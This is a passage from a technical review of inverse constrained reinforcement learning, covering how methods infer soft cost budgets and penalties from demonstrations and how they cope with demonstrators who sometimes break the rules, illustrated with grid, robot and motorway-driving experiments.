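The budgets in the appendix show that only some of these tasks test softness. On the grids, each forbidden cell has a cost of 1, and Gaurav and colleagues set the budget to 0.99 "to disallow any state of constraint value 1". This works for a deterministic policy in a grid where moves always succeed, because a single visit exceeds the budget. But the budget limits only the average cost, so a policy that randomises can enter one forbidden cell on 99 trips out of 100.

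The CartPole budgets are soft in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 50 covers about the first 69 steps in the forbidden region, out of at most 200, and a budget of 30 covers about 35. Gaurav and colleagues set these budgets high so that a cart that starts in the forbidden region has time to leave it. But the demonstrator earns no extra reward there, so unlike the delivery robot, it is not trading violations for reward. Ant and HalfCheetah are closer to that case, because running backwards is easier for both robots and their budgets of 5 and 15 allow some of it.

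For all these tasks, the demonstrator was a program trained with the true constraint. Gaurav and colleagues checked that the average cost of each dataset was within the budget, but they did not report how many individual trajectories broke the rule. The demonstrations may therefore contain many violations or almost none, so it is hard to tell whether the method recovered a soft constraint from a mix of compliant and violating trajectories or something close to a ban from almost entirely compliant ones.

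In a side experiment on the grids, they raised the budget to 2.99 and 5.99, and the learned cost function gave high costs to more cells. A little random slipping on Grid A lowered the constraint error. They suspect that a suboptimal demonstrator would cause the method to infer false constraints under which the demonstrator's mistakes are optimal.

### Motorway driving, where nobody knows the rule

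Two further tests used recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Gaurav and colleagues took about 100 trajectories from one stretch of road in the HighD dataset, which was filmed by drone. The car had to reach the end without a collision, and the cost function could depend only on its speed and its distance to the car in front. The budget was 0.1, so the constraint was almost hard.

The minimum gap between cars increased with speed in all three methods. At 72 km/h, they all put the minimum distance between the centres of the two cars at roughly 60 to 80 metres, or 3 to 4 seconds. Near 144 km/h, the new method put it at 125 to 150 metres, and the two baselines at 160 to 180. Only the new method did not penalise very large gaps, and it gave high costs to fewer of the situations that drivers had actually been in than the baselines did.

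This rule is more believable than the baselines' rules, but there is no true rule to compare it with. The method also fits the recorded drivers better partly by design, since the adjustment step explicitly limits the demonstrators' cost. The researchers chose the driving task, so if real drivers care about comfort or fuel as well as arriving, some of the inferred gap may reflect those preferences.

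The other dataset, exiD, covers motorway entries and exits. The researchers selected about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby and set the budget to 5. The learned constraint depends on the distance to the centre of the target lane and on the sideways speed. Far from the target lane, it discourages movement away from the lane, and close to the lane it allows movement in both directions. The imitation baseline penalised many of the drivers' own actions, and ICRL did not find a sensible constraint. However, a driver who wants to reach a lane will move towards it even without a constraint. The learned rule may just describe the goal of the manoeuvre, which would make this experiment a poor test of constraint inference.

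### Penalties learned by maximum entropy

A simpler approach is to learn how much each violation costs the demonstrator in points, without any budget. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as the cell, the move and the colour of the ground. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is

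$$r_C = r - w\cdot\phi ,$$

where $r$ is the known reward and $w$ holds one penalty per feature. They then treat the demonstrator as a Boltzmann demonstrator and look for the penalties that make the recordings most probable. The update is short:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{w}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\phi]\big).$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the bracket is the difference between how often a feature occurs under the current model and how often it occurs in the demonstrations. If steps on blue ground are more frequent under the model than in the demonstrations, the penalty on blue goes up. Learning stops when the two frequencies match, so one crossing of a flower bed lowers the penalty a little instead of removing the rule.

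For the delivery robot, with energy as the only feature, the penalty settles at 1.56 points per unit. With that penalty, a Boltzmann demonstrator takes the fast route on exactly one trip in three. An exact maximiser would be indifferent between the routes at a lower penalty, 1.33. The Boltzmann model randomises by itself, so it needs no budget to choose among mixtures of the routes. Like any fixed penalty, this one becomes too lax when the fast route's reward rises. When that reward is 12 points, the model uses 4.4 units of energy on average.

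Glazier and colleagues tested their method on 9-by-9 grids, where each ordinary step loses 4 points, reaching the goal earns 10, and breaking a constraint loses 50. The robot made a random move 10% of the time. Because a violation loses as many points as 12.5 steps, breaking a constraint on purpose is worthwhile only to avoid a very long detour. Most violations in the demonstrations were probably accidents, so the tests show more about how the method handles noise than about how it learns a rule that the demonstrator chooses to break.

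To compare their penalties with hard constraints, they convert each one into a probability that the step is forbidden:

$$\zeta = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\phi-\sigma}{\sigma}\right).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. This scale is more a convention than a measured belief, since a step with no penalty gets a probability of 0.27. A step counts as forbidden when $\zeta$ is at least 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4 standard deviations. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, with ten sets of 100 demonstrations, this rule produced fewer false prohibitions than the greedy search when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more.

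The tests on soft constraints used random grids with six constrained cells. False prohibitions became rare as the number of demonstrations grew, but it is less certain that the method also finds the true constraints. The 2021 paper reports that missed constraints became rarer too. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) dropped that measure because it also counts constraints that are not binding. The reason is sound, but false prohibitions alone cannot show that a method is too lax, because a method that never inferred any constraint would have a perfect score.

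The 2022 paper adds a transfer test on 50 random grids. The researchers learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the constrained cells. With 50 new demonstrations on the changed grid, learning that started from the old penalties was faster, matched the new demonstrations better and earned more reward than learning from scratch. The step costs and the goal's reward stayed the same, so the test does not cover changes in those values, which is when a penalty is most likely to fail.

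### Imitating the way people trade rules against goals

In the earlier of the two papers, Glazier and colleagues also study how an agent should combine the task with the learned penalties to act as a person would. People sometimes speed in an emergency, and their choices don't follow any fixed weighing of costs and benefits. The researchers start with two policies, one that ignores the constraints and one that includes the learned penalties, and compare three ways of combining them. The greedy method takes whichever action has the highest value under either policy. The weighted average mixes the action probabilities of the two policies. The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people deliberate.

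In that model, the decision-maker attends to one consideration at a time, here the task or the rules, and switches between them at random with fixed probabilities. At each moment, every option gains or loses according to how it compares with the average of the others on the consideration in focus. These gains and losses add up over time, and similar options inhibit each other. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest total at the end.

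The psychological model can produce choices that a weighted average of the task and rule policies cannot. Suppose the task policy gives three actions the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the middle action exactly 1/3, so one of the others always gets at least as much. People tend to pick this compromise most often, and the model reproduces this.

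In the experiment, the researchers generated 100 random grids, learned penalties from 200 demonstrations on each, and varied the weight on the rules from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The psychological model produced shorter paths than the weighted average, broke fewer constraints and stayed closer to the demonstrations. But the demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, not from people, so staying close to them is not evidence of human-like trade-offs. If anything, it is evidence against them, since the researchers used the model because people are not optimal. They listed experiments with human decision-makers as future work.

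### When the outcome is partly luck

The probability formula behind these penalties has a weakness when actions have random outcomes. It weights each trajectory by its chance of occurring times the exponential of its reward, which treats a lucky outcome as partly the demonstrator's choice.

Suppose a robot can take a sure 6 points or a gamble that gives 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble's weight is $0.5e^{10}+0.5e^{0}\approx 11{,}014$, against $e^{6}\approx 403$ for the sure option, so the formula predicts a gamble 96% of the time. But a demonstrator who compares the gamble's average of 5 points with the sure 6, and chooses in proportion to the exponentials of those values, gambles only 27% of the time. An observer who expects 96% and sees 27% will infer a penalty on the gamble that does not exist, which makes the learned rule too strict.

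Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using causal entropy. Entropy measures how random a choice is. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each action given only the current state, so the model cannot depend on luck that has yet to happen. Writing $H(\tau)$ for this sum along a trajectory and $\kappa$ for its weight, the problem that their algorithm solves in the experiments is

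$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\tau)+\kappa H(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi(\tau)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\phi(\tau)] .$$

The learned policy may visit each feature no more often than the demonstrator does. A multiplier $\lambda$ on each feature turns this limit into a learned cost $\lambda\cdot\phi$, and the solution has the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\Big),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

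Here $Q$ is the value of an action, $V$ is the value of a state, and $s'$ is the next state. Because $Q$ averages over the next states, the gamble in the example gets its true value of 5. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and raising $\lambda$ on features that the policy visits more often than the demonstrator. Baert and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when there are finitely many states and actions. For larger problems they replace the fixed features with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies.

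Their formulation also includes a budget, $\alpha$. In the printed update rule, a positive $\alpha$ unexpectedly makes $\lambda$ keep rising until the policy's feature counts are $\alpha$ below the demonstrator's, so a larger budget would make the policy stricter than the demonstrator. All eight experiments set the budget to 0, so they were unaffected, but none tested a positive budget. Even with a budget of 0, the policy may break a rule as often as the demonstrator does. However, the true rules in the experiments were mostly bans on certain places, and the demonstrators were agents trained to respect them.

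The experiments support the claim about luck. On a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose, the new method lost a little reward and violated the constraint slightly more often as the randomness increased. Two methods based on ordinary entropy, including ICRL, worked only when there was little randomness. The imitation baseline earned the most reward but did not learn to respect the constraint.

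The method also did well on the five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, with ten training runs each. Baert and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of time steps that break a rule, not the share of trajectories. With the entropy weight $\kappa$ at 0.0001, this rate was zero for three robots, 0.2% for the swimmer and 11% for a balancing pendulum. The swimmer's rate depended heavily on $\kappa$, rising to 33% when $\kappa$ was ten times smaller and to 12% when it was ten times larger. Choosing $\kappa$ would be difficult for a user who has no true rule to check against.

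On two motorway tasks, one with a minimum distance and one with a speed limit, the new method outperformed the others by a wide margin. These are the only tasks where the demonstrations certainly contain violations, because some cars start out breaking the rule. Even a demonstrator trained with the true rule could not avoid all violations.

### Work since 2023

Recent methods mostly avoid learning a cost function with a budget above zero. Zhang and colleagues require the constraint to hold at every step with probability 1. Gaurav's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, still focuses on learning a single constraint of any complexity. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns a constraint from demonstrations and uses it to train a safety filter for a controller,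 but the user has to choose the cost threshold.

Other methods learn a policy without inferring a cost function. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to visit costly steps as often as the demonstrator does, so that it incurs the same cost. This suits a demonstrator who is allowed some cost, but it yields no constraint to apply to a new task. Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, which also learns a policy directly, estimates whether each state resembles the demonstrations and keeps the value of actions in unfamiliar states below the value of the nearest demonstrated step. If the demonstrator regularly visits a forbidden state within a soft budget, the algorithm would classify that state as familiar and treat it as safe.

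*TraCeS* (2025) deals with a hidden budget well above zero, but learns from whole trajectories, each labelled acceptable or not. The agent is given neither the cost function nor the budget, and has to work out which steps used up the budget. In one test the budget was a total cost of 50 per trajectory, and the trained policies stayed within it while earning competitive rewards. The labels in these tests came from a program that knew the true cost. The training data also includes rejected trajectories, which a set of demonstrations normally lacks.

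## Can the size of the budget be recovered too?

Demonstrations can reveal how large a cost is relative to the budget, but only if the budget is binding, and they can't reveal the size of either. Most methods therefore ask the user to supply the budget. Gaurav and colleagues chose several of their budgets by trying two values and keeping one. Their simulated demonstrators kept to the same budgets, so the main results don't show what happens when the user guesses wrong.

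### Costs have no natural unit

If someone counts the delivery robot's energy in half-units, its routes cost 10 and 4 instead of 5 and 2, and its budget is 6 instead of 3, but the robot behaves exactly as before. For any positive number $k$,

$$J(\pi,kc)\le k\beta \quad\text{exactly when}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\beta .$$

Dividing by the budget turns every soft constraint into $J(\pi,c/\beta)\le 1$, so behaviour depends only on the ratio $c/\beta$. Multiplying the cost and the budget by a factor $k$ leaves a budget of zero at zero, so a change of unit cannot turn a ban into a soft constraint.

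Gaurav and colleagues give this as their reason for fixing $\beta$ in advance. They add that the learned cost must be able to take any value. Their own network does not meet this condition, because its final layer keeps every cost between 0 and 1. When costs have an upper limit, the choice of budget matters.

### Budgets that leave no trace

Suppose a robot's fastest route takes it past some plant pots, and it knocks one over on 2% of trips. Each broken pot costs 1, so the robot's average cost per trip is 0.02 without it trying to avoid anything. It would behave the same way under a budget of 0.05 or 0.5, so recordings of its trips show only that the budget is at least 0.02.

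The difference appears when the robot moves to a street where the fastest route breaks a pot on 10% of trips and a slower route never does. A budget of 0.05 allows the fast route on half of all trips, and a budget of 0.5 allows it every time. An observer who took the recorded average of 0.02 as the budget would allow the fast route on only one trip in five, which is too strict under either budget.

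An observer who knows the reward can at least check whether the budget is binding. A result in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* implies that a demonstrator who passes up an action with higher reward must be using the whole budget. If there is no such action, the budget could be any size above what the demonstrator uses.

### Which cost functions fit the demonstrator?

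Since many cost functions explain the same behaviour, the paper tries to describe all of them at once. It calls them the feasible cost set. The description uses three quantities, all of which assume that the demonstrator carries on as usual after the step in question:

- $V^c(s)$ is the expected total cost from state $s$ onwards.
- $Q^c(s,a)$ is the same total if the demonstrator first takes action $a$ in $s$.
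- $A^r(s,a)$ is the extra reward, positive or negative, that the demonstrator would collect by taking $a$ once in $s$.

The paper assumes that the constraint is hard or that the demonstrator never randomises. A cost function then belongs to the set if it meets these conditions in every state:

| Action $a$ in state $s$ | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes it | $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$ |
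| The demonstrator avoids it, and it would earn more | $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$ |
| The demonstrator avoids it, and it would earn the same or less | $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$ |

The last condition keeps the constraint minimal. If an action earns no more than the demonstrator's own, no constraint is needed to explain why the demonstrator avoids it. The 2024 preprint suggested that a policy which earns as much as the demonstrator by a different path must violate the constraint. The conference poster for *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* corrects this, stating that such a policy may or may not violate it.

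For a hard constraint, $V^c$ is zero everywhere, so the conditions only require that the demonstrator's actions have zero cost and that any action with a higher return has positive cost. For a soft constraint, $V^c$ is the part of the budget that the demonstrator still expects to use, and an action is too costly only if its expected cumulative cost exceeds $V^c$.

The paper also writes the set as a formula:

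$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A^r(s,a)+V^c(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^c(s')\big].$$

Here $\zeta$ is any positive function and $s'$ is the next state. The terms in $V^c$ cancel from one step to the next, so along any path they add up to the demonstrator's own expected cost. Every policy therefore costs

$$J(\pi,c)=J(\pi_E,c)+J(\pi,\zeta A^r).$$

When the budget is binding, the first term on the right is $\beta$. The second term is the extra cost of earning more reward than the demonstrator. If $\zeta$ is the same everywhere, this extra cost is $\zeta$ times the extra reward, and the constraint becomes "do not earn more than the demonstrator", which the convergence proof by Gaurav and colleagues also relies on. The feasible set contains both this rule and the true one, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell them apart.

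The paper claims that meeting the three conditions is enough to make the demonstrator optimal. That is right for hard constraints but not for soft ones, because the conditions check one action at a time. Suppose a robot passes two forks on a trip, with a budget of 3:

| | Demonstrator's choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First fork | 5 points, cost 2 | 4 points, cost 0 |
| Second fork | 3 points, cost 1 | 6 points, cost 2 |

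The demonstrator earns 8 points and uses the whole budget. The alternative at the first fork earns less and costs less, and the alternative at the second earns more and costs more, so all three conditions hold. But a robot that took both alternatives would earn 10 points at a cost of 2, so this cost function does not explain the demonstrator's behavior. A complete test is whether a single penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost makes every choice worthwhile. No such $\lambda$ exists here, because the first fork requires it to be at most 0.5 and the second requires it to be at least 3.

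The paper's experiments provide little evidence about soft budgets, because they use four grids and a maze with forbidden places. The learned policies came close to the demonstrator's reward and cost on the grids, but on two of them the learned constraint differed from the true one because some forbidden cells lay where the demonstrator had no reason to go.

### Demonstrators who randomise

When the budget binds, randomising is usually worthwhile, so assuming that the demonstrator never randomises excludes most of these cases. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 3 units and gains a third route that earns 8 points and uses exactly 3 units. It takes this route every time, because mixing the other two earns only 7.33. If the budget rises to 3.1, the best policy takes the fast route on one trip in 20 and the new route on the rest. The assumption holds only when the budget happens to match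 the cost of a suitable fixed policy.

With the original two routes, the conditions in the table rule out the true costs. Because the robot takes both routes, the first condition requires them to have equal costs, but the true costs are 5 and 2. If the costs were equal, the robot would always take the fast route.

The paper acknowledges that a randomising demonstrator reveals only the average of $Q^c$ over its actions. To say more, an observer needs to know whether the budget is used up and how the rewards of those actions compare. For the delivery robot, write $F$ and $S$ for the costs of the fast and slow routes. If the budget of 3 is used up, one trip in three by the fast route gives

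$$\tfrac13F+\tfrac23S=3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=9-2S .$$

The fast route earns more, so it must also cost more, which means that $S$ is below 3. The true costs (5 and 2) lie on this line, and so do the costs of 9 and 0 that the method of Gaurav and colleagues could learn. The extra facts therefore narrow the possible costs to a line but do not determine their exact values.

A demonstrator that does not randomise causes a different error. The proof that the budget is used up assumes that the demonstrator can take a higher-reward action with a small probability. A robot that must choose one route for all its trips takes the slow route, uses 2 of its 3 units of budget, and still passes up the fast route, which has a higher reward. An observer who applied the result would conclude that the slow route uses the whole budget and would never allow the fast one.

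### What happens if the budget is wrong?

Suppose first that the observer assumes a budget of zero when the true budget is positive. Costs can't be negative, so the observer must conclude that every recorded step costs nothing. This includes the fast route, which the delivery robot took on a third of its trips. A robot that relies on this conclusion always takes the fast route and uses 5 units per trip instead of 3.

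The zero-budget assumption is too strict about routes that never appear in the recordings. Suppose there is also a motorway that earns 20 points and uses 20 units of energy. The demonstrator ignores it because the fast route gives more points per extra unit of energy. The observer has to ban the motorway, since it earns more points and nobody took it. If the fast route later closes, the true rule allows the motorway on one trip in 18, but the inferred rule still bans it.

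If the assumed budget is too large and costs have no ceiling, the learned costs grow in proportion and the behaviour stays the same. The inflated costs do harm only when someone combines them with a budget from another source. For example, if the observer assumed a budget of 6, learned costs of 10 and 4, and then enforced the official limit of 3, even the slow route, whose learned cost is 4, would be forbidden.

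If the cost of each cell is capped, the extra cost has to go to other cells. For example, a path of five cells crosses a flower bed in one of them. The bed has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.99, so a demonstrator who does not randomise goes round. If the observer assumes a budget of 2.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per cell, the path goes over budget only if at least three of its cells have a high cost, so the learned rule includes at least two harmless cells. If the observer assumes a budget of 5.99, the path cannot go over budget, because its total cost is at most 5, and the learned rule lets the robot cross the bed.

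When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget on their grids, high costs spread and the constraint error increased. The ceiling probably contributed to the spread. Their explanation is that a looser budget lets the agent visit more high-cost states, but they did not test a version without the ceiling.

The ceiling suggests choosing a small budget, but a very small one is also a problem, because the network never gives a permitted step a cost of exactly zero, and these small costs add up over a long trip. In the motorway test, the budget was 0.1, the discount factor was 0.99 and trips could last 1,000 steps, so on the longest trips the drivers' steps had to cost less than about 0.001 each on average. A budget chosen to allow for these small costs depends on the network and is unrelated to how much cost the drivers were allowed.

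### What other data would settle it?

Changing the reward can reveal a slack budget. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the agent may choose the second action at most 75% of the time. The table shows how often a Boltzmann demonstrator would choose the second action as its reward rises above that of the first.

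| Extra reward for the second action | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |

At an extra reward of 0.5, the observer learns only that the cap is at least 62%. At 2, the demonstrator stops at 75%, although the reward alone would take it to 88%, so the observer can see the cap. The paper uses the example for the reverse problem, inferring an unknown reward under a known constraint. Once the cap is active, raising the reward of the second action doesn't change behaviour, so the observer can no longer tell from the recordings how large that reward is.

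Changing the available options can help determine costs that can't be worked out from one task alone. When roadworks close the slow route, the delivery robot goes out on 60% of days and otherwise stays in the depot, which uses none of the budget. If it has the same budget as before, $0.6F=\beta$, so the fast route uses 5/3 of the budget. Substituting this into the earlier equation, with $\beta$ in place of 3, shows that the slow route uses 2/3 of the budget. A single meter reading is then enough to fix the scale. For example, if the slow route uses 2 units, the budget is 3.

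Labels that mark whole trajectories as acceptable or not can also locate a limit that the demonstrator never reaches, but the scores that *TraCeS* learns from such labels are only substitutes for the true costs, and the user must still decide what share of trajectories must be acceptable. Labels on single trips suit a limit that applies to every trip. Under an average limit of 3 units, a trip that uses 5 is neither acceptable nor unacceptable by itself, so the labeller would have to judge batches of trips. If the labeller accepted batches averaging 2.9 units and rejected batches averaging 3.1, the budget would lie between these values.

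## What happens to standard methods when demonstrators break the rule?

A ban, unlike a cost budget, allows no high-cost trajectories, but demonstrators break bans too. Most constraint inference methods look for bans, so a demonstration that breaks one is false evidence that the banned behavior is allowed. How much this harms the result depends on how the method uses the demonstrations.

### Strict searches

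Scobee and Sastry's search can never forbid anything that a demonstrator did. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write this as a condition that the forbidden trajectories must not include any recorded one, however rare. Suppose the demonstrators step on the flower bed once in every hundred trips. The chance that no recording contains a crossing is 37% with 100 recordings and below 1% with 500. Extra recordings remove false prohibitions when demonstrators always comply, but here they make the search more likely to miss the real rule against stepping on the flower bed.

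The damage also depends on how the researcher words the candidate prohibitions. If the candidate is "do not step on flowers", one crossing rules out the ban everywhere. If each candidate forbids a single cell, a crossing rules out bans only on the cells it touched, but the robot may still cross often. Suppose five parallel lanes lead across the bed, each worth 3 points, and one recording uses the middle lane. The search can still forbid the other four, but a Boltzmann robot then crosses the bed on 71% of trips, compared with 92% if there were no ban.

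### Classifiers and smoothed scores

Other methods train a classifier to tell the demonstrators' steps from those of a reward-seeking policy. If a share $d$ of the recordings and a share $p$ of the policy's trajectories cross the bed, and the classifier sees equally many of each, its best score for the bed is

$$\frac{d}{d+p},$$

where 0 means forbidden and 1 means safe. In the original garden, a robot with no rule crosses on 71% of trips, so $p$ starts at 0.71.

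The smoothed likelihood behind ICRL multiplies the probability of a crossing by a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1. Learning stops when the model crosses the bed as often as the recordings do:

$$\frac{20.09\,\phi}{20.09\,\phi+8.39}=d .$$

The table compares these scores for the garden. The "penalty" column applies to methods that add the logarithm of the classifier's score to the reward.

| Recordings that cross the bed | Strict ban | Classifier's first score | Penalty for crossing | Score under the smoothed likelihood |
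|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Kept | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| 20% | Lost | 0.22 | 1.5 points | 0.10 |
| 50% | Lost | 0.41 | 0.9 points | 0.42 |
| 80% | Lost | 0.53 | 0.6 points | 1 |

Crossing the bed earns 1 point more than going round it, so a penalty of 1.5 points keeps a reward-maximising robot off the bed, but a penalty of 0.9 doesn't.

The classifier's score also gets worse as training goes on. Once the policy obeys the rule, $p$ falls towards zero, and the only crossings left in the new data are the demonstrators'. The score then rises towards 1, and the classifier learns that the bed is safe.

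With the smoothed score, the ban weakens more gradually, but it disappears once 71% of the recordings cross the bed. At that rate, the demonstrators cross as often as a robot with no rule, so the score reaches 1. The neural-network version can give a misleading score at much lower crossing rates, because it trains the policy under a small budget and each crossing has a cost of $1-\phi$. If the budget is 0.01 and 20% of recordings cross, the policy can match that rate only if each crossing has a cost of 0.05, which requires a score of 0.95. That score implies that the bed is almost certainly safe, even though four in five demonstrators avoided it.

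*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses a classifier that keeps the forbidden examples found in earlier rounds, so the learned rule does not weaken once the policy obeys it. But the method labels every demonstrated state as safe. It picks forbidden examples from trajectories that get more reward than the demonstration, and at first uses only states more than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated state. In a two-dimensional reaching task with four demonstrations, that distance was 0.12, so a single demonstrated state that broke the rule would have excluded every state within 0.12 of it from the initial forbidden examples.

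Peng and Billard criticise the smoothed likelihood because it sometimes marks demonstrated states as forbidden when the policy visits them too. This is an error when demonstrators always comply, but it is also what allows the method to learn a rule that demonstrators sometimes break.

### The benchmark's test with contaminated recordings

Liu and colleagues tested this in their 2022 benchmark. They inserted random actions while recording their trained demonstrators, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained steps that broke the true rule. The main test used HalfCheetah, which must not go more than 3 units behind its starting point. They compared four methods:

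- GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning) adds the logarithm of a classifier's score to the reward.
- BC2L (binary classifier constraint learning) uses a classifier's output as the constraint and trains a policy to respect it.
- MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) is the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues.
- VICRL (variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning) is the benchmark's own method, which learns a distribution over scores.

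As the share of contaminated trajectories rose, the learned policies broke the rule more often and earned less reward before their first violation. GACL and BC2L got worse the most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80% contamination. This order is consistent with the garden table, where the smoothed score still gives a strong ban at 20% but not at 80%.

The percentages don't carry over directly, because Liu and colleagues counted a trajectory as contaminated if it had at least one forbidden step, while the scores depend on the steps. An episode on HalfCheetah lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a dataset with 80% contaminated trajectories could contain many forbidden steps or very few.

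The results with clean recordings also matter for judging which method is robust. These are the violation rates of the learned policies when every demonstration respected the rule:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 58% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 19% | 88% | 73% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 7% | 59% | 39% |

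On HalfCheetah, MECL broke the rule in 40% of runs even with clean recordings, while GACL never did. MECL's robustness may be partly due to this higher starting rate, which left less room for contamination to increase violations.

The appendix repeats the test on the other four robots but gives only training curves, without numbers or commentary, so the written ranking is based on HalfCheetah alone. On the swimmer and the pendulum, some methods already broke the rule so often after training on clean recordings that contaminated ones could not have made them much worse.

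### Noise in the environment

A demonstrator can also break the rule by accident, when the environment moves it into a forbidden state. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the robots' movements at every step, at levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods generally handled the noise until it reached 0.1. MECL and BC2L broke the rule less often with a moderate amount of noise, which Liu and colleagues attribute to stricter learned constraints. These two methods had broken the rule most on HalfCheetah with clean recordings, so stricter constraints were an improvement there. But the test measured only violations and reward, so it can't show whether the learned rules moved closer to the true one.

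Gaurav and colleagues measured this on a slippery version of their Grid A, where the agent had a set probability of moving in a random direction instead of the one it chose. As before, lower is better for both measures.

| Chance of a slip | Constraint error | Dissimilarity to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

With a 10% chance of a slip, the error falls from the equivalent of about four wrong cells to one. Gaurav and colleagues think this is because slips take the agent into cells it would not otherwise enter, so the method gathers evidence about more of the grid and learns to avoid more of it. With more slipping, it is harder to tell from the recordings what the demonstrator was trying to do, and the error rises again. Even at a 50% chance of a slip, it is no higher than with no slipping. However, the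 learned policy moves steadily further from the demonstrator's as slipping increases, partly because the reinforcement learning itself works less well on a slippery grid.

The method's budget of 0.99 probably helped too. A demonstrator who slips into a forbidden cell on one trip in ten has an average cost of 0.1, so the method can still give that cell its full cost of 1. A method that labels every demonstrated cell as safe would label that cell safe after a single slip.

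### Why human violations are harder

Random errors contaminate the demonstrations only mildly because they are spread out. But people mostly break a rule where they gain from it, and a reward-seeking policy goes to the same places. Suppose the flower bed has 20 cells, the only shortcut crosses one of them, and half of the recordings contain a violation. If each violation touches one cell at random, 2.5% of the recordings touch the shortcut cell, and the classifier's first score for it is 0.03. If all the violations take the shortcut, the score is 0.41. The violation rate is the same, but the evidence against the rule is much stronger in the second case.

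The two kinds of violation can also push the inferred rule in opposite directions. Many methods treat any trajectory that earns more than the demonstrator's as a likely violation. If a demonstrator stumbles across the bed and loses time, lawful routes may earn more than the recorded one. The method then treats those routes as likely violations, so the rule can become too strict unless other recordings show that the routes are safe. If the demonstrator gains by taking the shortcut, few trajectories earn more, so the method finds less to forbid. It also treats the shortcut as safe, so the rule becomes too lax.

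The benchmark's motorway tasks don't test human violations either. Liu and colleagues considered a speed limit of 35 metres per second, but in many scenes the recorded car was already going faster at the start, so no policy could have complied. They set the limit at 40 instead and generated the demonstrations with agents trained to respect it. They call it unrealistic to assume that demonstrators always comply, and suggest modelling rules that demonstrators follow only with some probability.

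### Tests since the benchmark

Most later methods for inferring constraints still assume compliant demonstrators. Peng and Billard tested theirs only on safe demonstrations. The method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 penalises the network for scoring any demonstrated state as unsafe. This penalty has a weight of 10 in the loss, while two of the other terms have weights of 0.1 or less. The method also uses a learned model of the robot to generate variations on the demonstrations, and treats those that would earn more reward as violations. The proof that such variations must break the rule assumes that the demonstrator is compliant and optimal.

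Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose how confident to be that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. Their method also indicates when there are too few demonstrations to reach that confidence. More demonstrations can fix a dataset that is too small, but not one that contains violations, because the same people would keep breaking the rule at the same rate.

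A more recent test of contaminated demonstrations comes from imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a rule. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) uses demonstrations of a pick-and-place task in which the robot's movements must satisfy a geometric condition. The researchers added errors of four different sizes and trained 16 policies on different amounts of data. They chose the sizes by increasing the errors until the altered demonstrations consistently failed the task. Each error is correlated with the previous one, so the robot drifts away from the condition, as a tired operator's hand might. This is more realistic than independent random actions, but the errors still don't benefit the robot.

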